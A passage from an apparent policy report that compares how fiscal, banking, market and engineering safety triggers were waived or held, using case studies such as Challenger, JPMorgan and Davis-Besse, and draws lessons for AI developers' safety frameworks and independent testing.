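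After the euro crisis, the EU reversed the vote on fines, so that a fine recommended by the Commission would take effect unless a qualified majority of governments voted against it. Spain and Portugal still avoided fines in 2016 because the Commission no longer wanted to impose them. The Council had found in July that neither country had taken effective action, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure* records. The standard fine for Portugal was 0.2 per cent of GDP, or about €359 million. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017) states that no exceptional economic circumstances justified a reduction. But the Council cancelled the whole fine because Portugal had submitted a "reasoned request" that pointed to its past reforms and promised to do better.

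By November 2026 no euro-area country had paid a fine for its deficit. Bulgaria may be the first, according to 李 (2026), *保加利亚或成首个因赤字超标受罚的欧元区成员国*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. BNT's *European Commission Recommended that Bulgaria Be Fined for Non-Compliance* reports that the country's deficit is heading for 5 per cent of GDP this year, and that the Commission has recommended a fine of up to 0.02 per cent of GDP, which ministers were due to consider on 11 December. Fakti.bg's *EC recommends a fine for Bulgaria over excessive deficit* puts the maximum fine at €25–26 million, which is about a hundredth of the amount by which Bulgaria's deficit exceeds the limit.

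The EU lowered its fines in a 2024 reform, after the Commission had argued that smaller ones would be easier to use. The maximum is now 0.05 per cent of GDP every six months, according to the Council of the EU's *Excessive deficit procedure*. This follows the advice in Halac and Yared's work on weak penalties that society should choose a rule it can enforce. A fine this small may not deter anyone by itself, but the finding that leads to it can also cost a country some of its EU funding.

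The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* compares each country's figures with the four underlying limits, on deficits, debt, spending growth and the budget balance adjusted for the economic cycle. From 1998 to 2021 countries complied in slightly more than half of all cases. Several northern countries complied in two-thirds or more, while France, Italy, Greece and Portugal complied in a third or less. After 2011 the EU tolerated deviations of up to 0.5 per cent of GDP from two of the limits. The average shortfall settled at about that size, so governments seem to have treated the tolerance as part of the allowance.

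The tracker ignores legal exceptions, so a breach in its data is not always a failure of enforcement. Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary* reports that 19 member states were using a clause that allows temporary extra spending in 2026. In March, however, the European Fiscal Board, an independent advisory body, criticised the Commission for assessing budgets too mechanically, according to Agence Europe's *European Fisal Board warns against “mechanical” application of Stability and Growth Pact*.

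### The savings-and-loan crisis

In the early 1980s American regulators weakened a trigger by changing both the limit and how institutions measured themselves against it. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, used short-term deposits to fund long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose sharply at the end of the 1970s, a thrift might pay depositors 12 per cent while it earned 7 per cent on old mortgages. By the end of 1982 more than 400 thrifts, with assets of about $220 billion, were insolvent if one ignored goodwill and other intangible assets.

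The thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, was supposed to make them keep a minimum level of capital, meaning assets in excess of what they owed. It lowered that minimum from 5 per cent of deposits to 4 in November 1980, and to 3 in January 1982. It also let thrifts depart from ordinary accounting. A thrift that sold old mortgages at a loss could spread the loss over up to ten years. One that took over an insolvent competitor could record the amount by which the competitor's debts exceeded its assets as goodwill, an asset, and write it off over up to 40 years.

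Suppose a thrift has assets of $104 million and deposits of $100 million, so its capital is $4 million. It sells mortgages with a book value of $20 million for $12 million. Under ordinary accounting, it records the whole $8 million loss immediately, so its capital falls to minus $4 million and it is insolvent. If it spreads the loss over ten years, it records only $0.8 million in the first year and reports capital of $3.2 million. That would have failed the 5 and 4 per cent rules, but it passes the 3 per cent rule.

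The regulator was lenient partly because closing every insolvent thrift in early 1983 would have cost an estimated $25 billion. The federal fund that insured thrift deposits held about $6 billion, and Congress had not provided the money needed. Officials also hoped that interest rates would fall. Rates did fall, and many thrifts recovered.

Many others did not, and because the government insured their deposits, savers had little reason to withdraw their money. The owners of an insolvent thrift had nothing more to lose, and a risky property loan could make them rich while leaving the insurer to bear the loss if it failed. New laws in 1980 and 1982 had widened the range of loans they could make. When property prices collapsed in Texas and elsewhere, the losses multiplied. The insurance fund was itself insolvent by the time Congress approved new money for it in 1987, in a law that also required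 regulators to be patient with thrifts in depressed regions. Congress abolished both the fund and the Bank Board two years later.

Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (2000), put the final cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid $124 billion and the thrift industry paid the rest. Delay explains only part of the difference between $25 billion and $153 billion, because the crash in property prices would have hurt thrifts anyway and some of the later losses came from fraud. But insolvent thrifts had the most reason to gamble, and forbearance allowed them to stay open and do so.

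### Prompt corrective action

Congress concluded that regulators had had too much freedom. In 1991 it introduced prompt corrective action, which sorts banks and thrifts into five categories by their capital and imposes requirements on those in the lowest three. An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan to rebuild its capital, normally within 45 days, and cannot grow freely while it does so. If its capital falls to the next category, regulators can make it raise money or replace its managers. A bank whose tangible equity falls to 2 per cent of its assets is critically undercapitalised. Regulators must then generally close or take control of it within 90 days, unless they document why another course would be better.

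Prompt corrective action was meant to close banks while they still had some capital, so that the insurance fund would lose little or nothing. The 2008 financial crisis was its first severe test. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Bank Regulation* (2011) that more than 300 banks had failed since 2008, at a cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion. Every bank that went through prompt corrective action for lack of capital and then failed caused the fund a loss. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those from banks that failed without going through it.

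GAO attributed this to capital being a lagging indicator. A bank reports a loss only after it accepts that its borrowers won't repay. For example, a bank with assets of $1,000 million and capital of $60 million, or 6 per cent, is in the top category on this measure. If $100 million of its property loans have lost half their value but it hasn't yet written them down, its true capital is $10 million, about 1 per cent of its assets. When it records the loss, it falls straight from the top category to the bottom one, skipping the categories where early corrections were supposed to happen.

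Examiners had often criticised the banks' management, poor loans or heavy dependence on property before their capital fell, and GAO recommended that regulators consider adding earlier triggers. Regulators told GAO that the system still had some value because it encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly.

Rebel Cole and Lawrence White, in *When Time Is Not on Our Side* (2017), estimated the cost of closing failing banks late. They studied more than 400 banks that regulators closed between 2007 and 2014, and asked when each would have closed if regulators had counted its bad loans more realistically. Earlier closure could have saved up to $18.5 billion, or 37 per cent of what the FDIC expected to lose on these banks. This upper estimate relies on hindsight about which banks would fail.

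Silicon Valley Bank was still officially well capitalised when it collapsed in March 2023. Higher interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds by about $15 billion, nearly as much as its equity, but accounting rules let it report most of them at their old value. Thrifts had reported healthy capital in 1982 for much the same reason. Congress had made the response to low capital more automatic without ensuring that reported capital would fall in time. AI developers face a similar problem if they rely on measures of past progress, as Anthropic found when it recognised an acceleration in its research only after it had happened.

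### Triggers that held

Stock-market circuit breakers have held most reliably. American exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent the market closes for the day. The index reached the first limit on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading stopped all four times without anyone having to decide whether the fall was serious enough. Economists still disagree about whether such halts calm investors or make them rush to sell before trading stops.

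Exchanges have changed the limits between crises rather than during them. In October 1997 an earlier version, set in index points, closed the market after a fall of about 7 per cent. Critics considered that too sensitive, and the next year the exchanges replaced it with limits that started at 10 per cent. They tightened the limits after a sudden crash in 2010. In China, by contrast, circuit breakers introduced on 1 January 2016 closed the market on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended them that week.

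Switzerland's debt brake has worked for much longer. Voters approved it in 2001 with about 85 per cent in favour, and it has applied to federal budgets since 2003. It sets a ceiling on ordinary spending:

spending ceiling = revenue × (trend output ÷ actual output).

If revenue is 80 billion francs, the government may spend about 81.6 billion when output is 2 per cent below trend, but only about 78.4 billion when output is 2 per cent above it. Officials record any overspending in a special account, and the government must make up for it in later years. Federal debt fell from about 124 billion francs in 2003 to 97 billion in 2019.

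Parliament has relaxed this rule twice. The budget was already in deficit when the brake took effect, so parliament allowed several years to close the gap. During the pandemic it used an escape clause for extraordinary spending, which requires a majority of all members in both chambers. It then extended the deadline for making up that spending from the six years the law normally allows to 2035. Parliament relaxed the rule openly both times, and the ceiling on ordinary spending stayed in force.

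In 2011 the US Congress asked a committee of its own members to find at least $1.2 trillion of savings over ten years. If the committee failed, automatic cuts known as the sequester would fall about equally on defence, which Republicans wanted to protect, and on domestic programmes, which Democrats did. After the committee failed, Congress delayed the cuts by two months and reduced the first year's total from $109 billion to $85 billion, but they took effect on 1 March 2013.

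Congress soon made exceptions. That April, about a week after unpaid leave for air traffic controllers began delaying flights, it let the aviation agency move money to end the leave. Four budget deals then raised the limits on agency spending, together covering every year from 2014 to 2021. The cuts to benefit programmes, by contrast, have outlived their original end date of 2021. OMB's *BBEDCA 251A Sequestration Report FY2025* (2024) lists seven laws that extended them, eventually to 2031, and two more that extended the Medicare part into 2032. Each extension created savings on paper, which lawmakers could set against the cost of the bill's other provisions.

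The sequester cut most Medicare payments by 2 per cent, including payments to doctors. Congress suspended that cut for nearly two years during the pandemic but otherwise let it stand. However, it would not apply the SGR formula's cut of more than 20 per cent to doctors' payments.

### Five features compared

The table lists the rules as they stood when their triggers mattered. Lawmakers or regulators overrode the first four, and the last three held, at least in part. Prompt corrective action falls in between, because regulators mostly followed it but it took effect too late.

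| Trigger | Who measures | Is action automatic? | How long it lasts | Who bears the cost | Who can amend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare's SGR formula | Medicare officials | Yes | Until Medicare recovers the excess | Doctors | Congress |
| PAYGO | OMB, with exclusions Congress chooses | Yes | A year at a time | A few benefit programmes | Congress, in the same law that breaks the rule |
| EU deficit procedure | The Commission, from official statistics | No, ministers vote | Until the country corrects its deficit | The government and its citizens | Member states and the European Parliament |
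| Thrift capital rules, 1980s | The thrifts, under the regulator's accounting rules | No | Closure is permanent | Owners and the insurance fund | The regulator, within limits set by Congress |
| Prompt corrective action | The banks, with checks by examiners | Mostly | Until the bank rebuilds its capital, or permanently | Owners and managers | Congress, with regulators setting most ratios |
| Circuit breakers | Exchanges, from a public index | Yes | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | Traders, thinly spread | Exchanges, with the market regulator's approval |
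| Swiss debt brake | Federal officials, by formula | Yes, for each budget | Permanent | Government departments and the public | Voters for the principle, parliament for the details |
| 2013 sequester | OMB | Yes | Months for agencies, years for Medicare | Agencies and Medicare providers | Congress |

Who controlled the measurements distinguishes the triggers that held from those that were overridden better than whether the triggers were automatic. The triggers that held relied on figures that the people under pressure could not easily adjust, whereas thrifts kept their own books and Congress decided what went on the PAYGO scorecard. The SGR cuts and the PAYGO sequester were both automatic on paper, but Congress stopped them by passing new laws. A public measure does not guarantee that a trigger will hold either, since the deficit limit was not enforced against France and Germany even though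 everyone could see how far over it they were.

Cost and duration seem to matter a good deal. A 15-minute halt costs an investor little and ends automatically, and a 2 per cent cut is much easier to bear than one of 27 per cent. The power to amend a rule matters most when it belongs to those who want to escape it. Congress could reset the PAYGO scorecard to zero with one sentence in a bill it had to pass anyway, while a Swiss government that wanted to abolish the debt brake would have to win a referendum. Congress could also have cancelled the 2013 sequester, but the parties disagreed about what should replace it, so the cuts took effect by default.

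A voluntary AI safety framework shares most of these features with the overridden triggers, because the developer controls the test, the response and the policy, and a pause is disruptive and has no fixed end. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms is closer to a circuit breaker, because the stop disrupts little and the time limit is clear.

This comparison is suggestive, but it cannot show that any of the features made a trigger hold. There are only eight cases, chosen because their outcomes were known, and the features overlap. Circuit breakers are automatic, brief, not very disruptive and based on a public index, so we can't tell from their record which of these features mattered. China's circuit breaker had the same features and lasted less than a week.

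Causation may also run the other way. Lawmakers may accept automatic rules only where they expect the consequences to be bearable, and a public that wants low debt may both vote for a strict rule and punish politicians who overspend. The Swiss vote of 85 per cent fits that explanation at least as well as it fits the idea that the formula itself kept debt down. Research on more countries has the same difficulty. Belu Manescu, Bova and colleagues (2023), in *Do National Fiscal Rules*, found that merely having a national budget rule made no apparent difference to whether a country complied with the EU's rules. Countries that had well-designed national rules and followed them did comply more often, but their governments probably already cared about their deficits.

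## Official inquiries: waived limits before accidents and losses

Budget records show when officials overrode a trigger, but rarely what they knew or told each other. After a disaster, investigators can obtain private memos and question people under oath. They did so after the loss of a space shuttle, two collisions involving American warships, a bank's trading losses and the discovery of severe corrosion at a nuclear plant.

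### The launch constraint on the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, and the second was supposed to hold if the first failed.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces damage to the O-ring seals to the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The designers had expected no damage. When it appeared, engineers calculated that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches, and tests showed that it could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA approved flights based on that margin of about 5 per cent.

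In June 1985 engineers took apart a joint at a booster's nozzle and found that the first O-ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches and had begun to erode the second O-ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a launch constraint on the next flight and all later ones. Under Marshall's rules, an open problem with a critical part blocked launches until engineers had fixed it or had good reason to think it would not recur on the flight.

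Mulloy also had the power to waive the constraint, and he did so for six flights in a row. He told the Commission that a constraint obliged him to check before each flight that the latest damage was within past experience and that the earlier analysis still held. He believed the ring had failed because a leak test had missed a bad seal. Technicians tested the nozzle joint by pumping in air, and he thought the pressure had been too low to reveal a bad seal behind the joint's protective putty, so NASA raised it. But higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, and hot gas could reach the rings through them. After an earlier increase in pressure, the share of flights with damaged nozzle seals had risen from 12 per cent to 56. After this second increase, it reached 88 per cent.

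NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management. The Rogers Commission found that the shuttle programme's manager, its head in Washington and the launch director did not know about the constraint or the waivers. In December 1985 Thiokol, which made the boosters, asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, said he did it "because I was asked to do it". Marshall's staff marked the problem as closed on 23 January, which Mulloy said was a mistake. As a result, Challenger flew five days later with no constraint or waiver on record.

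The constraint applied only to the nozzle joint, but Challenger's leak was in a field joint, which connects two segments of the booster. Enforcing the constraint would still have grounded the shuttle. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned in July 1985 that the same failure in a field joint could kill a crew.

The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying if the seals were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Marshall's managers objected, and Thiokol's managers reversed the advice over their engineers' objections. The seals were about 31°F at launch. The launch director later testified that he would have waited if he had known of the 53-degree limit.

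Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that most of the people involved followed NASA's rules as they had come to understand them. Waivers were an official procedure, with analysis and signatures, and tests supported each decision to accept slightly more damage. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) applied much the same explanation, the normalisation of deviance, to both accidents. The report is not independent support for Vaughan's argument, because she largely wrote the relevant chapter, according to the NASA history *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. Her argument explains the waivers better than it explains Marshall's failure to report them, which broke a written rule. It also doesn't fit Boisjoly, who never came to regard the damage as normal.

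### Two destroyers with expired certifications

In June 2017 the American destroyer Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. In August the destroyer John S. McCain collided with another merchant ship near Singapore, killing ten, as VOA reported. Both destroyers were based in Japan. Navy crews were supposed to hold current training certifications in up to ten areas, including seamanship.

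GAO told Congress that September that 37 per cent of these certifications had expired for the crews of cruisers and destroyers based in Japan, up from 7 per cent in January 2015, according to GantNews. More than two-thirds of the expired certifications had lapsed at least five months earlier, Navy Times (2017) reported. The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017) reports that Fitzgerald had no current certification in any of the ten areas and McCain lacked six, although the Navy objected to these findings.

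The Navy had doubled the number of ships it based overseas since 2006, but it set aside no training periods for those in Japan. Crews trained while under way or in the short gaps between voyages. When a certification lapsed, commanders could approve a risk mitigation plan, which listed precautions and let the ship keep sailing. The Navy intended these plans for short periods of high demand, but in Japan they became routine.

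Unlike NASA's leaders, senior naval officers knew about the practice. GAO had also warned in May 2015 that the ships in Japan had no dedicated training time. The Navy later planned to change the ships' schedules but had not done so before the collisions.

It is less clear how far the expired certifications contributed to the deaths. The Navy's own inquiries found that both collisions were avoidable and blamed basic errors in navigation and seamanship, which better training might have prevented. But a crew doesn't lose its skills on the day a certification expires, and lapses were common. CNN (2017) reported that eight of the 11 cruisers and destroyers in Japan had expired seamanship certifications. Even if lapses had no connection with collisions, there would be about a 51 per cent chance that both ships had expired certifications (8/11 × 7/10). The two destroyers had worse training records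 than the group average, but two ships provide only weak evidence.

### JPMorgan's higher limit and new model

In 2012 a JPMorgan Chase office in London lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. One of its traders had taken such large positions that rivals called him the London Whale. The main public record is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by staff from both parties on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

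One of JPMorgan's limits was on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. The bank calculated this estimate so that losses should exceed it on only about one trading day in 20. The limit for the whole bank was $125 million. In mid-January 2012, the London trades pushed the bank over that limit for four days in a row. Senior executives, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved an increase to $140 million until the end of the month.

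Just before the increase expired, the office adopted a new model for calculating value at risk. The office's own figure dropped overnight from $132 million to $66 million, though it had not reduced its positions. This brought the bank back under its original limit, and the traders kept buying. The portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March.

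The bank had a defensible reason to change models, since its staff believed the old one overstated the risk and had worked on a replacement for months. But the new model relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and it contained a formula error that made prices look less volatile. Going back to the old model in May almost doubled the office's reported average value at risk for the first quarter, from $67 million to $129 million. A better model may legitimately produce a lower figure, but the bank had a strong incentive to approve this one before the temporary limit expired.

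This was one of several limits that the office breached. Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* counts 330 breaches in the first four months of 2012, about four every trading day. Several limits tracked the same trades, so one decision could set off many alarms, which are easy to ignore when they are this frequent. When trades exceeded a limit, traders pushed for a new model instead of changing the trades, according to The Hill's *Senate report rips JPMorgan for skirting rules, disguising losses*. They also changed how they valued their positions. A bank spreadsheet from March put the year's losses at $161 million under the new method, instead of the $593 million the old one would have given.

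The bank's managers and its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, both received notices of the breaches. Officials at the regulator told the Senate that they had concentrated on parts of the bank that seemed riskier. But Treasury & Risk (2013) reports that the bank withheld other key information from the regulator.

### Seven more weeks at Davis-Besse

In 2001 inspectors at a nuclear plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the metal nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. That August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of similar plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it stopped the reactor for refuelling at the end of March.

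NRC staff drafted an order that would have forced Davis-Besse to shut down by the December deadline. FirstEnergy then offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February and to take precautions until then, such as running it slightly cooler. The staff accepted the offer and never issued the order.

In March 2002, workers repairing the nozzles found a hole in the lid about the size of a football. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick, which was not designed to hold the pressure, kept the coolant in. Nobody was hurt, but GAO later called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

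The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the staff had enough evidence to justify a shutdown, and had agreed to the later date largely to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy. He also concluded that the agency had come to demand near-absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although its rules allowed it to close one if it lacked reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism and said the decision was reasonable given the information available.

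FirstEnergy had given the NRC incomplete information. Its staff knew that boric acid had built up on the reactor lid, and a photograph from 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits, but the NRC officials who agreed to the delay did not know how bad the deposits were. In 2006 the company admitted that its employees had misled the regulator and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

The extension probably did little damage. The corrosion had been developing for several years, so 47 more days made the hole only slightly deeper. The deadline concerned cracked nozzles, and nobody at the NRC had been looking for a hole in the lid. As in the Challenger case, the limit covered one fault and the danger came from another nearby. A stop can still help, because people who examine a machine for one fault may find a different one, as the workers at Davis-Besse did.

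### Ways around the limits

The table shows which ways around a commitment appear in each case.

| | Challenger | Destroyers | JPMorgan | Davis-Besse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver or extension | Six waivers by the manager who had set the constraint | Approval to sail without current certifications | Higher limit for less than two weeks | Seven weeks beyond the deadline |
| Change of standard or measurement | Damage acceptable if within past experience | None apparent | New model halves the measured risk | None apparent |
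| Substitute measures | Leak checks at higher pressure | Precautions in the mitigation plans | None apparent | Cooler operation and other precautions |
| Doubt favours continuing | Engineers had to show that a cold launch was unsafe | None apparent | Managers dismissed a warning from another risk measure | Staff wanted firm evidence of danger |

All four organisations gave some form of formal permission to exceed their limits, and none announced that it was abandoning them. Most permissions were narrow, covering one flight, a few weeks or a gap in training. In the shuttle programme and the Navy, managers kept renewing them. JPMorgan didn't need to renew its temporary increase because its new risk model brought measured risk back under the limit. An AI developer could do the same by granting a short waiver for a model that fails its test, then adopting a new test before the waiver expires.

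The burden of proof mattered most at NASA and the NRC. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that engineers normally had to prove a shuttle was safe to fly. On the night before Challenger's launch, managers instead asked them to prove it was unsafe. Boisjoly had seen worse damage after a cold launch but had no data to quantify the effect. He was in much the same grey zone Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

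### What the inquiries could not see

Inquiries, like Rasmussen's evidence on drift, leave out the cases that ended without an accident. Suppose an organisation grants 900 well-founded waivers, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, and 100 careless ones, each with a 2 per cent chance. On average, about three disasters will follow. Investigators will find a waiver behind every disaster, and about two-thirds of those waivers will be careless. They might easily conclude that waivers are reckless and usually lead to disaster, although 90 per cent of the 1,000 were well founded and 99.7 per cent did no harm.

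*NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) reports that nearly 6,000 waivers were in effect when Columbia was lost. Of these, 1,672 covered flaws in critical systems, about twice as many as when Challenger flew. By then, two of the shuttle's 113 flights had ended in loss, so managers could tell almost nothing from the mere existence of a waiver about whether the next flight would end in disaster. A member of the Columbia board told *Time* that every launch was going to have waivers and that many were legitimate.

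But such large numbers were themselves a danger. Thousands of the waivers covered parts that no longer flew or that NASA had redesigned, and some were duplicates. An earlier review had warned that the volume made the accepted risks "invisible" to the managers who approved launches. JPMorgan's 330 breaches may have had a similar effect.

Inquiries also give little attention to limits that held. On 27 January 1986, the day before the accident, the same management team called off Challenger's launch because of high crosswinds. The crosswind limit was much like a stock-market circuit breaker, since anyone could read the wind speed and waiting would probably delay the launch by only a day. Obeying the seal constraint would have meant grounding the shuttle until engineers redesigned the joint. But the Columbia board notes that NASA did stop launches, sometimes for months, over damaged wiring and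 cracked fuel-line parts, which engineers clearly saw could destroy a shuttle. This suggests that the outcome depended not only on schedule pressure but also on whether people had already classified a fault as minor.

Challenger's managers made a selection error when they considered the effect of cold. They compared only the flights with seal damage and saw no clear pattern. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights. Seals had suffered damage on three of 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, but on all four flights at 63°F or colder. NASA had these figures before the launch. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. This overstates the evidence slightly, because the Commission drew the line between warm and cold after seeing the results.

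Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war. Those who learned how it had ended rated that outcome as more likely than others did, even when he asked them to ignore it. Someone reading the Challenger memos after the accident knows which ones to take seriously, but the NASA official who signed an earlier waiver for the seals, in 1983, recalled that the booster was "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

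The Columbia board made a similar objection to Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission who had compared the shuttle launches to Russian roulette. A person playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may be fatal, whereas NASA's managers believed they had a safety margin. A flight with damaged seals was often followed by several without damage, so the evidence was mixed at the time. This makes the managers less culpable, but their analysis was still unsound because they had never explained why the seals were failing.

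In February 2012 another of JPMorgan's risk measures estimated a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year on the London trades, and a risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". The eventual loss was very close to it, but partly by coincidence, because the measure estimated an extreme outcome rather than the most likely one. The manager should have investigated the figure, but he could not have known that it would be nearly right.

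Investigators can also oversimplify history. The Columbia board wrote that NASA had downgraded the risk rating of Challenger's seals before the accident, much as it later did with Columbia's foam. But the Rogers Commission's documents show that NASA gave the joint a stricter rating in December 1982 because it could no longer rely on the joint's second sealing ring, though some staff kept using the old rating.

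Measuring how often waivers at AI developers lead to harm would require a record of every waiver and every release that a gate delayed, including those that never made the news.

### What the investigators recommended, and what lasted

The Rogers Commission called for a new booster joint, an independent safety office and a policy on who could impose and remove launch constraints. NASA redesigned the joint, and it never failed again before the shuttle retired in 2011. But the Columbia board found that NASA's leaders had gradually undone the management reforms as they cut safety staff and handed more work to contractors.

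The board then wanted an independent engineering authority to control all technical requirements and waivers. Warwick quoted one member as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." NASA created such an authority and cut the number of waivers to about 500 by 2005. Some of the outside experts who checked NASA's progress still criticised its leaders, writing in a statement on SpaceRef that poor management had made the return to flight slower and more costly than necessary. But when the first shuttle to fly after Columbia lost another large piece of foam, NASA stopped flights for almost a year.

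GAO urged the Navy to assess the risks of basing ships overseas and to reconsider crew sizes and workloads. The Navy cancelled its existing mitigation plans and set up a separate group in Japan to oversee training and certification, so that the officers who needed a ship at sea no longer decided alone whether its crew was ready. In 2021, GAO found that the Navy still routinely assigned fewer sailors to its ships than were needed according to its own studies. The Navy had tightened its control over exceptions but had not fully removed the pressure that led to them.

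According to MLex's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the Senate subcommittee recommended that regulators make banks identify large internal derivatives portfolios and test whether their hedges work. In response to what had happened in London, it also wanted regulators to investigate any new model that substantially lowered a bank's measured risk. JPMorgan paid about $1 billion in penalties. In December 2013 regulators adopted rules requiring banks to show that their hedges reduced specific risks, but relaxed some of those requirements in 2019.

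After Davis-Besse, an NRC task force made about 50 recommendations, and the agency ordered regular inspections of reactor lids. GAO complained in 2004 that the NRC still had no clear guidance on when to shut a plant down, the decision its inspector general had criticised. The inspections continued, and in 2010 one of them found new cracks in the nozzles of Davis-Besse's replacement lid. The corrosion had not yet become serious, and FirstEnergy kept the plant shut until it had repaired the nozzles.

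## Controlled experiments on limits, auditors and near misses

After a disaster, investigators cannot easily tell whether it would have happened without a particular waiver or compliant inspector. Experimenters can change the conditions for a randomly chosen group and compare its results with those of a control group. Economists and psychologists have done this for several pressures that also affect AI developers, including dependence on the company one is testing and uncertainty about where the danger begins.

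### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gas, and reports the readings to the state regulator. The rules bar a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allow the regulator to strike off auditors who file false reports, but each plant chooses and pays its own auditor.

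In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Plants had been paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for two years, while the other 240 went on choosing their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

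- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges came back unannounced and repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

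Near the end, the same engineers also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors that such visits were possible. This let the researchers see what ordinary auditors did when they expected no check.

For airborne particles, the ordinary auditors reported 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent above it. The auditors placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19 per cent belonged there. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

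Under the new rules, these false passes fell by about 80 per cent. Firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from selecting more honest firms. Auditors working under the new rules still placed 39 per cent of plants just below the particle limit, when the true figure was 14 per cent.

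About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because the dirtiest ones had cleaned up their waste water. The share of legal readings rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues explain that plants responded to honest measurement where they had reason to fear a penalty, and the regulator was far more likely to punish extreme violations. It issued a closure warning or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases above ten times the limit.

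Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the money mattered, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible for it at the same time. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits.

An AI developer that tests its own model is even less independent than a Gujarati auditor, because it is auditing itself. When developers bring in outside testers, they usually choose the testers and may control what the testers publish, as Anthropic did with METR. In the experiment, the same audit firms reported differently when the arrangement changed, which is a strong reason not to rely on a tester's integrity alone.

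The repeat checks would be much harder to copy in AI evaluations. Particle pollution has a unit and a legal limit, and a second engineer can measure the same chimney again two weeks later. But two competent teams can get different results from the same AI model because one is better at drawing out its abilities. Disagreement would then be poor evidence of dishonesty, and a bonus for matching the second team's results could encourage everyone to use the same weak methods.

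A suspicious pattern would also be harder to spot. The researchers could see the cluster of readings below Gujarat's limit only because they had hundreds of readings to compare. Anthropic's "less than a factor of two", which METR put at 1.97, looks a little like one of those readings, but a bias can't be shown from one figure.

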